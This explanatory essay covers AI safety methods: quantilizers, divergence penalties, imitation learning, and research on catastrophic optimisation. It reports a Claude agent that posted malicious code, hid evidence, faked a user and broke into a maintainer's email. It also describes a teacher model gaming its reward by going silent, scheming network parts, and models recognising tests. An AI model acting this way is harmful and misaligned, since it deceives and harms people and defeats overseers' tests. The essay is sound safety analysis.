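A lower score on a test question is a mild failure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of this kind are harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. Limiting the system's abilities by the right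 amount avoids the catastrophe and gives valuable results. How far these findings apply in practice depends on whether the real world meets the theorem's conditions.

Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, gave a much more urgent warning in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading.

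Field's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested. By his account, the agent tried to complete a challenge by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers became an obstacle, it hid the evidence, created a fake user to support its request and broke into a maintainer's email.

This is serious misbehaviour, but the incident alone doesn't establish that optimisation caused it. Text written by people contains many lies and false identities, so a model could have learned these tricks by imitation. Reinforcement learning may then have taught the model to use them whenever they help to complete a task. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any current approach has a better than even chance of keeping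 superintelligence under control.

### Choosing from the best tenth of human actions

If copying is too limited and strong optimisation too risky, a designer might try something in between. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one such method, the quantilizer, which the institute introduced in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as the ones people would take. The program ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top share q. At q = 1 it copies people, and as q shrinks it comes closer to taking the best action that anyone might take.

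A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never takes an action more than ten times as often as people do, so it causes at most ten times as much expected harm, provided that harm can't be negative. If people choose a disastrous plan once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 1,000, even if the plan has the highest reward.

A divergence penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer. The quantilizer's divergence from people is ln 10, or about 2.3. A policy limited only by the same divergence can choose the disastrous plan 32% of the time. Divergence is an average, so nearly all of it can come from one rare action, while the quantilizer's limit applies to every action separately.

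Choosing q means weighing the measured gain against what the reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for this purpose. Suppose the omitted goals can only lower the true score, and people lose k points on them on average. The quantilizer's true score is then at least its measured score minus k/q. If people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and lose 1 point on the omitted goals, the guarantees are as follows:

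| Share q | Average measured score | Largest expected loss on omitted goals | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy everyone) | 50.0 | 1 | 49.0 |
| 0.5 | 54.0 | 2 | 52.0 |
| 0.1 | 58.8 | 10 | 48.8 |
| 0.01 | 63.3 | 100 | −36.7 |

Mild selection improves the worst-case guarantee here, but strong selection makes it much worse. The top 1% might still be excellent in practice. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about omitted goals. Carey proves that if those goals could raise or lower the score without limit, only plain copying has any guarantee.

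Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the program that optimised for points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimisers in all three games. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than plain copying in the jumping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two.

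MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, and people take each one 10% of the time, independently, so they complete all ten once in ten billion attempts. If each of these steps scores higher than the alternatives, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of human actions at every step will take all ten every time. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the probability to at most one in a billion, but few systems can choose a long plan before they start.

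### When the copy is only approximate

Quantilizers and divergence penalties both need a distribution of human actions, but developers have only a model of one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) why staying close to the model may not mean staying close to people. Suppose a careful accountant never pays an unverified invoice, and a copy of the accountant pays one with probability 0.001. The accountant's divergence from the copy is only 0.001. A new policy identical to the copy has zero divergence from the copy but infinite divergence from the accountant, because it sometimes pays an unverified invoice.

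A good imitator has to leave some probability for such actions. It can't be certain what the person would do in a situation it has never seen, so it gives at least a little probability to every simple pattern, including "act normally until something new happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If describing that change of behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it a probability of around one in a million. An optimiser can follow the pattern with certainty and diverge from the imitator by a total of about 14 nats, however long the new behaviour continues.

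Cohen and colleagues prove a precise version of this for an idealised learner that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. More data helps very little, because it rules out the pattern only for events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

They also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to get cheerful replies from the student, with a limit on the teacher's total divergence from the original model. At a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the program that measured cheerfulness gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used up much of the divergence limit at the start to establish the silence, after which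 staying silent added almost no divergence.

At a limit of 10, the teacher managed this only some of the time, but its behaviour still got worse. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the original teacher to the limit-10 version 85% of the time and to the limit-20 version 89% of the time. A divergence of 10 is enough for the trained teacher to always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers go silent even that often, so the trained teacher probably differed more from human teachers than from the model of them.

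The silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though they spread the same total divergence over more words. A developer who limits the average divergence per word may therefore allow a complete change of behaviour in a long task.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence scored well because of a quirk in the reward, so the result doesn't confirm the claim that the best policies for an advanced optimiser are simple. The failure was also annoying but far from catastrophic. However, the experiment explains how Cohen can argue both that copies are safe and that they are bad at restraining optimisers. An imitator that acts on its own predictions takes a one-in-a-million action about once in a million attempts, while an optimiser can search for that action and take it every time.

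As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives a teacher a 95% chance of replying and a 5% chance of staying silent, and another gives a 100% chance of replying, the imitator replies 95% of the time, never stays silent, and asks the person the other 5% of the time. A policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person, as long as one of the plausible models is correct. Nobody yet knows how to build it for a large language model, and its caution may also rule out good ideas that no person would have had.

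### What experiments could settle

Developers could repeat the silent-teacher experiment with today's models and measure how far a model must diverge from the original to acquire various simple, inhuman habits. If the required divergence rises quickly as the original model improves, divergence penalties are safer than Cohen and colleagues' theory suggests. If it hardly changes, developers should stop relying on these penalties for long tasks.

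Researchers could also test Krueger's worry on a small scale by training networks to copy an artificial planner that always looks exactly five moves ahead, then testing them in situations where looking six moves ahead changes the best choice. Networks that switch to the better move have learned to plan without learning the five-move limit. Researchers could then vary the range of situations in the training record to find how broad it has to be before networks learn the limit.

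Cohen and Hutter claim that training wears away a scheming part of a network, one that imitates people only during training. Researchers could test this by building a network with such a part and continuing to train it, though this wouldn't show how often one develops by itself. Researchers could also give the Claude agent's challenge to the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which would help to show where the deception came from. The earlier model might fail only because it is worse at the task, so they would have to compare how often each version tries to deceive people, as well as how often it succeeds.

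Tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to be looking for. A model that behaves well in a hundred tests may have learned to behave well or to recognise a test, and the results would look the same either way.
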